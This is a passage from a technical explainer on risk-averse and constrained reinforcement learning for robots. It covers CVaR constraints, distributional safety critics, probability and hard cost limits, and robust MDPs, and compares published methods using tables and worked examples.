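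Hau and colleagues found a counterexample in 2023, and *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (Godbout and Durand, 2025) explains why the method fails. In its version of the example, α is 0.5 and the first step leads to state 1 or state 2 with equal probability. In state 1, the policy takes action 2 if the risk level is at most 0.5 and action 1 if it is higher. The calculation does not change the probabilities, so the level stays at 0.5 and the policy takes action 2. But the episodes that pass through state 1 are the worst half. To represent them, the adversary would have to double the probability of state 1, which would raise the level to 1 and switch the policy to action 1. The calculation therefore leaves out the combination that actually occurs, in which the whole tail lies in state 1 and the policy takes action 2.

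Godbout and Durand prove that such errors never make the calculated CVaR of the policy's reward worse than the true one. They also prove that no better algorithm can deliver the bonus. In the same example, the best action in state 1 is different for starting levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, yet the risk level on arrival is 0.5 in all three cases. A policy that chooses actions using only the state and the risk level therefore can't take the best action in all three.

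The impossibility result concerns using a single deterministic policy for all levels of α. A developer can still train a policy for one chosen α, with the remaining budget as memory, and Godbout and Durand recommend training for specific levels. The developer then has to choose α before training, and a buyer who wants a different α may need a new policy.

### The price in data

The cost part of the gradient depends only on rollouts in the tail. Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, say this reduces sample efficiency by a factor of 1/α. They optimised the CVaR of the return directly with 400 episodes per update, so 20 episodes contributed to the gradient at α = 0.05 and only four at α = 0.01. With SafeDojo's 16 imagined rollouts per scene, α = 0.1 would leave 1.6 rollouts in the tail.

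Training with a CVaR constraint wastes less data, because every rollout still contributes to the reward part of the gradient. But the cost part is no less noisy, and the factor λ/α multiplies that noise.

One remedy is to produce bad episodes more often. Greenberg and colleagues prove that if a developer could sample directly from the tail, the variance of the gradient estimate would fall to at most α times its former value. Their sampler approximates this by learning which conditions lead to the worst returns, such as hard braking by the car in front, and generating them more often. Weights then correct for this oversampling. The method needs control over the training conditions, which developers have in a simulated home but often lack in a real one.

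### When training ignores success

Greenberg and colleagues found a more serious problem than noise. In their Guarded Maze, a simulated agent loses one point per step, up to 32 points, and gains 16 for reaching a goal. The short path passes through a zone where, in 20% of episodes, a guard takes an average of 32 points. The short path has a higher mean return than the long path but a worse CVaR at α = 0.05.

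Standard CVaR training found neither. During training the agent took the long path in up to half of the episodes in a batch, but those episodes were never among the worst 5%, so the optimiser did not use them. Greenberg and colleagues call this blindness to success. In most updates, the agent wandered until it had lost 32 points in every one of the worst episodes. Their returns were therefore identical and equal to the threshold (VaR), which made the factor (C − VaR) in the gradient zero, and learning stopped. More data would hardly help. If 25% of episodes share the same worst return and α is 0.05, the chance of getting a nonzero gradient within a million updates of 400 episodes each is below one in ten million.

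CeSoR starts with α = 1, ordinary training on the mean, and gradually lowers it to the target over the first 80% of training, so successful episodes count early on. Used alone, this schedule taught the agent the short path, because training on the mean favours it. With the sampler alone, the agent still ignored successful episodes. Together they taught it the long path, because it learned from successful episodes and also met the guard more often than usual. In a simulated driving task with α = 0.01, CeSoR reduced the CVaR of the cost by 28% compared with the baselines. Standard CVaR training did worse on this task than training that ignored risk, even when measured by CVaR.

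A separate reward term should help, because success then counts even when it lies outside the cost tail. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) shows that it does not always help enough. In its version of the maze, the short path costs 2 without a guard and 20 with one, the long path always costs 4, and the cost limit is 5. With a guard in 15% of episodes, the short path has a mean cost of 4.7, so it satisfies a limit on the mean, but its CVaR at α = 0.05 is 20. SAC with a multiplier on mean cost took the short path in all ten training runs. WCSAC, which estimates the CVaR with a distributional critic, often took neither path. McCarthy and colleagues attribute this to the critic, which overestimated the long path's cost and so kept the agent from exploring it.

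ORAC adds optimistic exploration to WCSAC. It trains several critics and treats disagreement between them as a sign that the agent knows little about an action. For such actions, it assumes a reward at the high end of the critics' estimates and a CVaR at the low end, and shifts exploration towards those that look best under these assumptions. The shift fades to zero during training, and the policy itself still learns under the CVaR constraint.

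| Guard probability | WCSAC runs that found the long path | ORAC runs that found the long path |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 60% | 100% |
| 0.10 | 30% | 80% |

ORAC also needed fewer steps, averaging 230,000 compared with 308,000 at the higher guard probability, with failed runs counted as 500,000. McCarthy and colleagues added a small bonus in one corner of the maze because agents in early trials did not explore the long path enough.

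The advantage was smaller in Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated navigation tasks. The robot had to reach a goal or press the right button without hitting obstacles, and the limit on the CVaR was 10. Each row below averages ten training runs with 100 test episodes each, and gives the CVaR at the α used in training.

| Task | α | WCSAC reward | WCSAC CVaR | ORAC reward | ORAC CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
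| Goal | 0.5 | 33.8 | 8.7 | 34.2 | 8.9 |
| Goal | 0.25 | 32.1 | 10.6 | 32.8 | 10.0 |
| Button | 0.5 | 14.2 | 11.9 | 13.9 | 9.6 |
| Button | 0.25 | 10.1 | 11.4 | 11.2 | 12.7 |

The differences in reward are smaller than the variation between training runs. WCSAC exceeded the limit in three of the four settings and ORAC in one, so training with a CVaR constraint does not guarantee that the finished policy meets it. ORAC also does not guarantee safety during exploration, and assuming that unfamiliar actions have low costs would be dangerous when training on real hardware.

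Kim and Min address both the noise and the exploration. With the remaining budget in the state, the critic receives its only signal at the end of the episode, and in most episodes that signal is zero. They split the critic into two functions. One, g, predicts the probability that the episode will end in the tail. The other, f, is the predictive tail value, the expected future return counted only if the episode does end there. Written for costs, its Bellman equation is

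f(s, y, a) = E[ f(s′, y′, a′) + g(s′, y′, a′) · c ].

If a robot scrapes a wall when the episode has a 30% chance of ending in the tail, 30% of the scrape's cost counts immediately. The critic therefore gets a training signal from the scrape right away instead of only when the episode ends. To explore, the algorithm varies the starting budget as well as the actions, so the agent sometimes takes more risk and sometimes less.

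In the two-choice decision problem, the algorithm reached a CVaR of 2.45, close to the optimum of 2.50. In a grid with obstacles it scored −55.84, about halfway between the risk-neutral policy's −58.37 and the optimum of −53.34. Both problems are small enough for tables instead of neural networks. In the grid, the algorithm found a good path only when Kim and Min first trained its functions on episodes from a risk-neutral policy. Greenberg and colleagues had tried a risk-neutral start for standard CVaR training in the Guarded Maze, but it only steered the agent towards the short path.

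## How does a distributional critic estimate the tail of the cost?

A distributional critic predicts the distribution of future cost for each state and action. It can learn from every recorded step, including steps taken by earlier versions of the policy, whereas methods that train on sampled rollouts learn about the tail only from the few rollouts whose cost falls in it. Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic (WCSAC) was an early method with a distributional critic, and most later ones change one part of it.

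### The distributional Bellman equation

An ordinary safety critic stores one number for each state and action, the expected future cost. A distributional critic treats the future cost Z(s, a) as a random variable and learns from the equation

Z(s, a) ≝ c(s, a) + γZ(s′, a′),

where ≝ means that both sides have the same probability distribution, γ is the discount factor, and the next state s′ and action a′ are random.

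Suppose a robot scrapes a wall, at a cost of 1, and then enters a corridor where the rest of the run costs 20 with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise. Without discounting, the total cost from the scrape onwards is 21 with probability 0.1 and 1 with probability 0.9. An ordinary critic stores only the mean, 3, whereas a distributional critic adds 1 to every cost in the corridor's distribution and so keeps the 10% chance of a cost of 21.

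A neural network cannot store an arbitrary distribution, so each method stores a summary. Some use a mean and variance, and others use a set of quantiles, such as the cost that 90% of outcomes stay at or below.

### WCSAC: a mean, a variance and a formula

Yang and colleagues train two networks, one for the mean Q and one for the variance V. The mean follows the ordinary Bellman equation. Their equation for the variance simplifies to

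V(s, a) = γ²{ E[V(s′, a′)] + Var[Q(s′, a′)] }.

The first term is the average uncertainty that will remain after the next step, and the second is the uncertainty about where that step will lead.

They then assume that future cost has a Gaussian distribution, the symmetrical bell curve. Its CVaR has a closed form:

CVaR_α = Q + [φ(Φ⁻¹(α))/α] · √V,

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ its cumulative distribution function. For α = 0.1, Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28, the density there is 0.1755, and dividing by 0.1 gives a factor of 1.755. If the critic predicts a mean of 6 and a variance of 9, the CVaR is 6 + 1.755 · 3 ≈ 11.3. Under a limit of 10, this action would pass on its mean and fail on its CVaR. The factor rises to 2.67 at α = 0.01 and falls to zero at α = 1, where WCSAC becomes SAC with a multiplier on mean cost.

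Training repeats these steps:

1. Run the policy, and store each state, action, reward, cost and next state in a replay buffer.
2. Draw a random batch from the buffer, and use the formula to estimate the CVaR of the current policy's actions in those states.
3. Update the reward critics and both cost networks. The loss for the cost networks compares the predicted Gaussian with the one that the Bellman equations give. It is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations.
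4. Update the policy to lower E[ω log π(a|s) − Qʳ(s, a) + λ · CVaR_α(s, a)], where Qʳ is the predicted reward. The ω term rewards some randomness in the actions, which helps exploration.
5. Update the multiplier by lowering E[λ(d − CVaR_α(s, a))]. This raises λ when the average predicted CVaR exceeds the limit and lowers it otherwise.

The critic predicts discounted cost, so the limit must also be expressed as a discounted total. With γ = 0.99 and violations spread evenly over 1,000 steps, an undiscounted total of 15 corresponds to a discounted total of about 1.5.

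"Worst-case" in the method's name refers to CVaR. Yang and colleagues call a policy safe if the CVaR of its future cost is at most d at every step. This does not cap the cost of the single worst rollout. A policy whose cost is 100 in 1% of rollouts, 5 in another 9% and 0 in the rest has a CVaR of 14.5 at α = 0.1, so it would satisfy a limit of d = 15.

### What a Gaussian misses

Costs in robot tasks are rarely Gaussian. They cannot be negative, many rollouts cost nothing, and a few can cost a great deal. Policy A, from the mug example, has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 4.52. Policy B has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.84. Even a critic that learned these numbers perfectly would give the following estimates:

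| α | Policy A, Gaussian CVaR | Policy A, actual CVaR | Policy B, Gaussian CVaR | Policy B, actual CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.6 | 4 | 3.7 | 3.6 |
| 0.1 | 9.9 | 15 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 0.05 | 11.3 | 18 | 4.7 | 5 |

The formula works well for policy B, whose costs cluster around their mean. For policy A, which has rare disasters, the formula's estimate is too high at α = 0.5 and much too low further into the tail.

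Tangri and Calliess measured a related error in two simulated tasks. In EcoAnt, a four-legged robot runs on a limited battery, and in PointGoal, a robot drives to a target past hazardous areas. After training, the cost limit was typically 6.1 standard deviations above the mean cost in EcoAnt and 5.0 in PointGoal. If costs followed a Gaussian with the same mean and standard deviation, they would exceed the limit about once in a billion episodes in EcoAnt and once in ten million in PointGoal. The actual violation rates were about 2 million times higher in EcoAnt and 30,000 times higher in PointGoal.

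These factors do not apply to CVaR estimates, because they concern the probability of crossing a distant limit, where a Gaussian tail is extremely thin. They also come from the policies' measured costs, not from a trained WCSAC critic. The possible error in a CVaR is smaller. For a given mean and standard deviation σ, the CVaR of any distribution is at most σ√((1 − α)/α) above the mean. At α = 0.1 this maximum is 3σ, compared with 1.755σ for a Gaussian. At α = 0.01 it is 9.95σ, compared with 2.67σ. The Gaussian assumption therefore matters most, and can be most wrong, when a developer chooses a small α to guard against rare accidents.

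### Storing quantiles instead

*Refined Risk Management in Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Distributional Safety Critic* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2022) replaces the two cost networks with an implicit quantile network. This network takes a number τ between 0 and 1 as an extra input and predicts the τ-quantile of future cost. For τ = 0.9, it should return a cost that only one outcome in ten exceeds.

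To train it, the algorithm draws two random values, τ and τ′, and computes the error

δ = c + γZ_τ′(s′, a′) − Z_τ(s, a).

A positive δ means that the prediction was too low, and the loss gives it a weight of τ. A negative δ gets a weight of 1 − τ. At τ = 0.9, an underestimate counts nine times as much as an equally large overestimate, so the prediction settles where one target in ten lies above it. The loss is also quadratic for small errors, which makes the updates smoother. The critic estimates the CVaR by averaging its predictions for random values of τ between 1 − α and 1. This method doesn't assume a bell-shaped cost distribution, so a well-trained quantile critic could return 15 for policy A.

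The journal version, *Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2022), compares the two critics. Both produced safe behaviour when costs were Gaussian, but the quantile critic did better when costs were not Gaussian and generally made the robot more cautious. In a navigation task with hazards and a fragile vase, the quantile critic at α = 0.5 was the safest of seven methods. However, the training curves for that task show only mean cost per episode, so readers cannot use them to check whether the critic estimated the tail correctly.

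A quantile critic that predicts each quantile separately can put them in the wrong order, with the 95th percentile below the 90th. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) trains a critic whose quantiles cannot cross. It also adds the accumulated cost to the state, much as Chow and colleagues added the remaining budget.

### Trust regions for CVaR

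If the robot breaks the limit badly early in training, WCSAC's multiplier may grow so large that the robot stops moving. TRC (Kim and Oh, 2023), which first appeared in 2022, avoids the multiplier update by applying the CVaR limit inside a trust region, as CPO does with a mean limit. Kim and Oh derive an upper bound on the CVaR of policies near the current one, and each update is meant to raise reward while keeping an approximation of that bound within the limit. They report that in navigation tasks with several simulated robots and a real wheeled one, a Jackal, TRC achieved 1.93 times the performance of other safe methods and satisfied the constraints in every experiment.

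TRC can update the policy only with fresh rollouts, which are hard to collect on complex robots. In *Efficient Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trust Region Conditional Value at Risk*, Kim and Oh (2022) adapted it to stored data. If an older policy chose an action with probability 0.2 and the candidate policy would choose it with probability 0.4, the action counts double in the estimates of cost and squared cost. The method also takes smaller steps when the current policy has moved far from the ones that collected the data. When Kim and Oh fed stored data to the original TRC without these corrections, violations increased.

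Both versions calculate CVaR with the same Gaussian formula as WCSAC. Their upper bound on CVaR therefore holds only if costs are Gaussian, and it does not protect against the error in policy A's estimate.

In simulation, the off-policy version had the fewest violations and the highest scores, defined as total reward divided by one plus the number of violations. Training at α = 0.125 rather than α = 1 reduced violations further in three of the five standard simulated tasks. It made little difference in the other two, which had the least stable robots, a walker and a four-legged "doggo".

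On the real Jackal, TRC and its successor each completed ten test episodes without a violation, while CPO had a failure. Ten episodes are too few to give strong evidence about the tail of the cost. WCSAC was not tested on the real robot because its policy stayed at the starting position in simulation.

### Reducing bias in the critic's targets

Each of these critics learns partly from its own predictions. The target for one step is the observed cost plus the predicted cost from the next state, so an error in that prediction spreads to earlier steps in the episode. *Trust Region-Based Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Constraints* (Kim, Lee and Oh, 2023) addresses this problem with a method called SDAC.

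A target can also include the observed costs of several steps before a prediction. Longer targets depend less on the critic's errors but vary more from one rollout to the next. SDAC mixes targets of every length, working backwards from the end of a recorded episode. At each step it shifts the later target distribution by the observed cost, mixes it with the one-step target, and compresses the result into a fixed number of quantiles. A trace-decay setting controls how much weight the longer targets get.

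Raising that setting reduced violations in a navigation task but lowered the reward, which Kim and colleagues attribute to the extra variance. Across four navigation tasks at α = 0.25, SDAC met the constraint every time and had on average 1.78 times fewer violations than the next-best method. WCSAC's cost hardly changed between α = 0.25 and α = 1. Kim and colleagues attribute this to WCSAC's constraint, which averages the CVaR over states instead of applying to the cost of the whole episode.

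SDAC's critic stores quantiles, but its constraint reduces them to a mean and a standard deviation and applies the Gaussian formula again. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this score is not a coherent risk measure and that limiting it may reduce uncertainty rather than risk. For example, a policy that always costs 10 scores 10. If it instead costs nothing in a tenth of its rollouts, the mean falls to 9, but the standard deviation rises from 0 to 3 and the score at α = 0.1 becomes 14.3. The zero-cost rollouts raise the score, although the actual CVaR stays at 10. Kim and colleagues kept the formula because estimating CVaR with an extra threshold variable, as Chow and colleagues did, had made training unstable in earlier experiments.

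### How critic errors reach the policy

If WCSAC underestimates the tail, it penalises risky actions too little in the policy update and updates the multiplier λ as if the policy were closer to meeting the constraint than it is. With a limit of 12, the Gaussian estimate of 9.9 for policy A would lower λ by 2.1 times the step size at each update, while the actual CVaR of 15 should raise it by 3 times the step size. Training would then relax the penalty on a policy that breaks the limit.

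A distributional critic is more likely to underestimate the cost than to overestimate it, because the policy selects actions with low predicted cost, and some of those predictions are low only by mistake. The critic then uses the same actions in its next targets, which reinforces the mistake. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) counters this by discarding the lowest quantiles from its cost critics, which raises the estimates.

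Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya (2026), in *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic*, take the critic out of the multiplier update. Their method, SL-SAC, keeps a list of recent episode costs and sets

λ ← max(0, λ + β(CVaR_α of recent episode costs − d)).

A quantile critic still determines which actions the policy update penalises, but the size of the penalty now depends on what the robot actually did. If the critic underestimates the tail and high-cost episodes continue, the penalty weight λ keeps rising until they stop or their cost falls far enough.

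They also prove that if the critic's quantiles have a root-mean-square error of δ, its CVaR is wrong by at most δ/√α, or about 3.2δ at α = 0.1. A developer could subtract this margin from the limit, but δ depends on the true cost distribution, which is unknown. Keswani and colleagues leave the limit unchanged, partly because the critic's training loss quickly became small. This is limited reassurance, because the loss compares the critic's predictions with targets built from those predictions, and both could be too low.

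They tested SL-SAC on ten simulated tasks with a cost limit of 25, training five copies of each policy. It had the lowest mean cost in seven tasks, including one tie, and its mean cost was below the limit in all ten. Four of the tasks illustrate how it compares with the quantile version of WCSAC:

| Task | WCSAC mean cost | SL-SAC mean cost | WCSAC reward | SL-SAC reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, speed limit | 10.6 | 3.6 | 2,846 | 3,104 |
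| Hopper, speed limit | 15.4 | 12.5 | 1,040 | 1,293 |
| Car, reach goals | 6.8 | 10.1 | 10.3 | 22.2 |
| Point robot, reach goals | 3.2 | 16.9 | 5.5 | 11.0 |

SL-SAC was safer and more successful with the ant. The hopper costs varied too much between training runs to separate the methods. In the two goal tasks, SL-SAC earned about twice the reward but at a higher cost. In a driving simulator, every method stayed above the limit of 0.1, which allows almost no collisions.

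These gains are hard to attribute to the new multiplier rule because SL-SAC also trains its reward critics differently from WCSAC, with several pairs of networks and added noise. The results are also mean costs, and a mean of 16.9 allows a CVaR of up to 169 at α = 0.1. Training used α = 0.5, which is only mildly risk-averse. Policy A's CVaR at that level is 4, so it would satisfy a limit of 5 despite the two disasters.

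In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) measured the tail cost for a similar combination of a critic with 32 quantiles and a multiplier based on the CVaR of realised episode costs at α = 0.1. On the same point-robot goal task, again with a limit of 25, stronger penalties pushed the reward towards zero while the CVaR stayed above about 130. On a harder task with buttons to press, the CVaR stayed between 200 and 420. Realised costs are also a noisy signal for updating the multiplier. In a related method, Tetteh and Fleming used the ten most recent episodes, so the CVaR at α = 0.1 was the cost of the single worst one.

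The results were better for running robots with a speed limit. On the two tasks with the worst initial tails, three approaches brought the CVaR within the limit without losing much reward: a quantile critic with optimistic exploration, a version of it with an ordinary mean-cost critic, and standard multiplier methods with a stricter limit on mean cost. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the task mattered more than the critic. The running robots could often complete an episode that was both safe and rewarding, whereas the navigation robots' safe episodes either earned little or were too rare to bring down the tail.

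## How do worst-case and probability constraints differ from CVaR constraints?

A policy that meets a CVaR limit of d can still exceed d in some rollouts. A developer may instead want to limit how often that happens, rule it out, or make sure the limit still holds when the real world differs from the simulator. The table compares these demands and applies them to policies A and B, with α = 0.1 and a limit of 4.5.

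| Constraint | Formula | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability limit | P(C > d) ≤ α | met (0.1) | met (0.05) |
| CVaR limit | CVaR_α(C) ≤ d | broken (15) | met (4.5) |
| Hard limit | P(C > d) = 0 | broken (maximum 18) | broken (maximum 5) |
| Robust limit | E[C] ≤ d for every set of dynamics in a given range | depends on the range | depends on the range |

A policy that meets the hard limit also meets the CVaR limit, and therefore the probability limit. Policies A and B show that a policy can meet the probability limit without meeting the CVaR limit, or the CVaR limit without meeting the hard limit. The probability limit is equivalent to VaR_α(C) ≤ d, so it does not depend on how far the bad rollouts exceed d. Robustness is a separate matter because it concerns errors in the simulator rather than random variation between its rollouts.

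### Limiting the probability through the mean and variance

The simplest way to enforce a probability limit is to count the rollouts above d. At α = 0.02, though, a policy close to the limit produces only about two such rollouts in a batch of 100, and the count gives no warning about rollouts just below d. Tangri and Calliess designed Canary to avoid both problems. It relies on Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

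P(C ≥ μ + k) ≤ σ²/(σ² + k²), for k > 0.

Setting k = d − μ and requiring the right-hand side to be at most α gives the constraint

μ + σ√((1 − α)/α) ≤ d.

The left-hand side of the Cantelli constraint is the largest CVaR possible for a given mean and standard deviation (see the discussion of Gaussian critics), so a policy that meets the constraint also meets the CVaR limit. However, the constraint requires a wide margin between the mean cost and the limit, which grows from 3σ at α = 0.1 to 7σ at α = 0.02. Policy B would need a limit of at least 5.5, although its CVaR is 4.5 and none of its rollouts has a cost above 5.

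To train with this constraint, Canary needs the variance of the total cost C, and therefore the mean of C². If the robot keeps track of its cost so far, y, C² can be computed as a sum over steps, because a step with cost c raises the squared total by c² + 2yc. For example, a bump that costs 1 adds 1 to the squared total if it is the first cost, and 7 if the robot has already reached a cost of 3. With y added to the state, Canary can use CPO's trust-region updates under two constraints, the Cantelli constraint and μ ≤ d. When no nearby policy meets both, it first lowers the mean and then the Cantelli expression.

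Tangri and Calliess prove a worst-case bound, similar to CPO's, on how much a policy update can violate the constraint. The bound grows without limit as the discount factor approaches 1, so it guarantees nothing in their experiments, which use undiscounted costs.

### How noisy are the estimates?

The main argument for Canary concerns noise. Tangri and Calliess compare the relative variance of three estimates, meaning the variance divided by the square of the true value. For a batch of N rollouts, it grows in proportion to

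- 1/(pN) for counting rollouts above d, where p is the true probability of exceeding d
- 1/(αN) for CVaR
- 1/(fN) for the Cantelli constraint, where f is the share of rollouts with any cost at all.

The same rates apply to the gradients. With 1,000 rollouts and α = 0.02, the CVaR estimate depends on about 20 of them. If 90% of rollouts have some cost, the Cantelli estimate uses 900, even as α shrinks. In a test on IcyLake, a small grid with icy tiles that cost 1 per visit, the relative variance of the first two estimates rose as α shrank, while the Cantelli estimate's stayed flat.

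The advantage disappears when costs are sparse. If a robot touches a lit stove in 1% of rollouts and otherwise does no damage, f is 0.01 and only ten of every 1,000 rollouts are useful for the Cantelli estimate. The rates also leave out constant factors, which are assumed to be bounded in the proof. Policy A has a cost in 40% of its rollouts, but its two disasters account for 96% of the sum of squares, so its variance estimate depends on those two rollouts nearly as much as its CVaR does.

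### What Canary gives up

The September 2026 version of the paper compares the methods at α = 0.02 on three simulated tasks, with 30 training runs each. CVaR-CPO combines a trust region with a distributional critic. The version of CPO used here limits the share of rollouts with cost above d. All figures are averages over the second half of training.

| Task | Method | Rollouts above d | Training runs within 2% | Reward |
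|---|---|---|---|---|
| EcoAnt | Canary | 0.2% | 100% | 81 |
| EcoAnt | CVaR-CPO | 3.8% | 0% | 123 |
| EcoAnt | CPO | 3.0% | 0% | 203 |
| PointGoal | Canary | 1.1% | 87% | 4.0 |
| PointGoal | CVaR-CPO | 1.5% | 87% | 6.4 |
| PointGoal | CPO | 6.0% | 0% | 12.1 |
| IcyLake | Canary | 1.6% | 87% | 0.67 |
| IcyLake | CVaR-CPO | 2.0% | 53% | 0.93 |
| IcyLake | CPO | 4.1% | 7% | 0.96 |

Canary met the probability limit most reliably on EcoAnt and IcyLake. On PointGoal it tied with CVaR-CPO, which earned more reward on average, although the difference is close to the variation between training runs. Unconstrained PPO earned 1,321 on EcoAnt, 69 on IcyLake and 1.0 on PointGoal. Canary earned about 6% as much on the first two and two-thirds as much on PointGoal. Some loss of reward is unavoidable, since PPO exceeded the cost limit in 31–69% of rollouts. But on EcoAnt Canary exceeded it only a tenth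 as often as allowed, which suggests that a less cautious method could have earned more.

This caution comes mostly from Cantelli's inequality. In every EcoAnt and PointGoal run, the policy broke the Cantelli constraint on average in the second half of training. The mean was typically five or six standard deviations from the limit, short of the required seven. The probability limit held in most of these runs anyway, because the actual tails were lighter than the worst case the inequality allows for. A policy that satisfied the Cantelli constraint would probably have given up even more reward. The comparison does not report CVaR, and because the policies broke the Cantelli constraint, it does not guarantee anything about their CVaR either.

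A developer could also avoid the inequality and its built-in margin by estimating the gradient of the quantile itself from samples. Li, Ruan and Geng (2025) do this in *Tilted Quantile Gradient Updates for Quantile-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, and report that their policies met the quantile constraint and earned higher returns than competing methods. However, a quantile far out in the tail is still hard to estimate from few rollouts.

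### Fitting a curve to the far tail

Extreme value theory offers a way to estimate rare costs from less rare ones. For a wide range of distributions, the amount by which a value exceeds a high threshold approximately follows a generalised Pareto distribution:

P(excess ≤ x) = 1 − (1 + ξx/b)^(−1/ξ).

The scale b sets the typical size of the excess, and the shape ξ determines how heavy the tail is. Hydrologists use the same idea to estimate the height of a once-a-century flood from a few decades of records.

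Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, built this into a method called EVO. Each round of training collects the costs that lie above the mean, fits the curve to the excesses, and reads off a chosen quantile q of the fitted curve. The policy update, again a trust-region step in the style of CPO, then requires

E[C] + q ≤ d.

EVO thus works like a limit on mean cost with a safety margin that widens when the tail gets heavier. It also replays samples with very high cost or very high reward more often, so that the networks learn more from them.

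The theory requires a high threshold, and the mean is usually not high enough. Policy A's mean cost is 2, and its three rollouts above that cost 3, 12 and 18, so the ordinary rollout that cost 3 helps determine the shape of the tail. Gao and colleagues found that the curve fitted their training data better than a Gaussian overall, but could fit poorly when extreme costs were not much higher than normal ones.

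They typically fitted the curve to 20 samples. To reduce noise, they added samples from earlier policies and multiplied each cost by the ratio of the new policy's action probability to the old one's. A cost of 10 with a ratio of 0.5 therefore entered the fit as 5. This correction is right for estimating a mean, but for a quantile the cost should stay at 10 and the sample should get half the weight, so the fitted tail may be distorted.

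EVO's "zero-violation" guarantee covers only the new policy's *mean* cost, which stays within the limit if q is large enough to offset the error of the trust-region approximation. Individual rollouts can still exceed the limit. In the experiments, EVO's average cost quickly fell below the limit of 25 and stayed there, whereas WCSAC's did not on some tasks. Gao and colleagues also divided average reward by the share of training episodes above the limit, and EVO had the best score on seven of eight tasks. Neither result measures the cost of EVO's worst rollouts.

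### A budget that must never run out

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, aim for an almost-sure constraint, a hard limit that holds with probability 1. Like the CVaR methods with memory, their method adds the remaining budget to the state. The budget starts at d and falls with each violation. The robot earns its normal reward until the budget drops below zero, after which every step brings a fixed penalty n instead.

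With an infinite penalty, any policy with a finite expected score must stay within the budget with probability 1. The best such policy is also the best policy under the hard limit. Because the method changes only the environment, a developer can combine it with any standard learning algorithm and needs no Lagrange multiplier. Sootla and colleagues also trained a policy on budgets drawn at random between 5 and 100, which let them choose the budget after training. A user could adjust such a robot's caution without retraining it, whereas a single CVaR policy generally can't be adjusted to different values of α.

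In practice, training needs a finite penalty n for each step after the robot has used up its budget. On a double pendulum, raising n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of rollouts that exceeded the budget, but values of 10,000 and more produced new violations, probably because of numerical problems. A finite penalty also gives the robot no reason to limit the damage once the budget is gone, because the penalty per step is the same whether the robot stops or goes on to break a vase.

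Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*, avoid this by making the penalty λ times the total cost of any rollout that exceeds d. They also calculate how large λ must be. If R* is the best unconstrained reward and R₀ the best reward under the hard limit, then

λ ≥ (R* − R₀)/(αd)

ensures that the best policy exceeds d with probability at most α. An infinite λ gives the hard limit. The argument is short: the best policy must score at least R₀ after penalties and can earn at most R* before them, so its expected penalty is at most R* − R₀. Each rollout above d contributes a penalty of more than λd, which limits how many there can be.

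In the earlier mug example with a limit of 2, reckless behaviour gives R* = 10 at a cost of 20, and steady behaviour gives R₀ = 5.4. For α = 0.1, the formula gives λ ≥ 4.6/0.2 = 23. A weight just above 0.23 would make steady behaviour the best choice, so the formula's bound is safe but about 100 times larger than necessary. This penalty also has an advantage over a penalty on mean cost, under which steady behaviour was never the best choice. Here steady behaviour incurs no penalty because it stays within the limit.

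The memory of past costs becomes more valuable as the constraint gets stricter. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-Aware Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Non-Stationary Policies*, calculated the best reward in a ten-step problem with a cost limit of 15:

| Constraint | Best reward without memory | Best reward with memory |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 15.00 | 15.00 |
| CVaR, α = 0.5 | 12.07 | 14.40 |
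| CVaR, α = 0.1 | 9.40 | 13.93 |

A policy without memory has to act as if every rollout might already be close to the cost limit, whereas one that keeps track of its accumulated cost can take risks until it gets close. Much of the reward loss that appears to come from a strict constraint may therefore come from the policy's lack of memory.

### Does a hard limit hold in practice?

Sootla and colleagues tested five training runs per method with 100 rollouts each. On a pendulum task, none of their policies' rollouts exceeded the budget, while some from CPO and the Lagrangian methods did. On a harder navigation task with a point robot, a few of their rollouts exceeded it. A CVaR constraint at α = 0.01 came fairly close to the same safety on the navigation tasks, though a significant number of its rollouts still exceeded the budget. It failed on a task with a robot arm.

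If all 500 rollouts stay within the budget, the true probability of exceeding it could still be as high as about 0.6%, at 95% confidence. The method also does not keep the robot within the budget during training, when the robot has to exceed it to learn about the penalty.

More fundamentally, a hard limit may be impossible to meet. If a mug slips from the gripper once in a thousand attempts whatever the robot does, and a broken mug exceeds the limit, the robot can comply only by refusing to fetch mugs. If it cannot refuse, every policy has an infinite expected penalty and training has no basis for preferring one to another. *Safety-Polarized and Prioritized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) replaces the fixed limit with an order of priorities. Its method, MaxSafe, first minimises the probability of an unsafe outcome, then maximises reward among the safest policies. This always yields a policy,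 but even a small gain in safety outweighs any loss of reward.

### When the simulator is wrong

The probability, CVaR and hard limits all refer to the training environment. Suppose a robot drops the mug in 1% of simulated rollouts, at a cost of 20. Its mean cost is 0.2 and its CVaR at α = 0.1 is 2. If real mugs are greasier and the robot drops 15% of them, the mean rises to 3 and the CVaR to 20.

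A robust MDP replaces the single model of the world with a set 𝒫 of possible models and requires

max over p in 𝒫 of E_p[C] ≤ d.

If the drop rate can be anywhere from 1% to 15%, this robot would fail a limit of 2 on the worst-case mean cost. It would pass a limit of 3, even though its CVaR is 20 under one of the models in the set. Limiting the worst-case mean does not control the tail, so a developer who wants both robustness across the models and control of the tail has to limit the maximum CVaR over the set.

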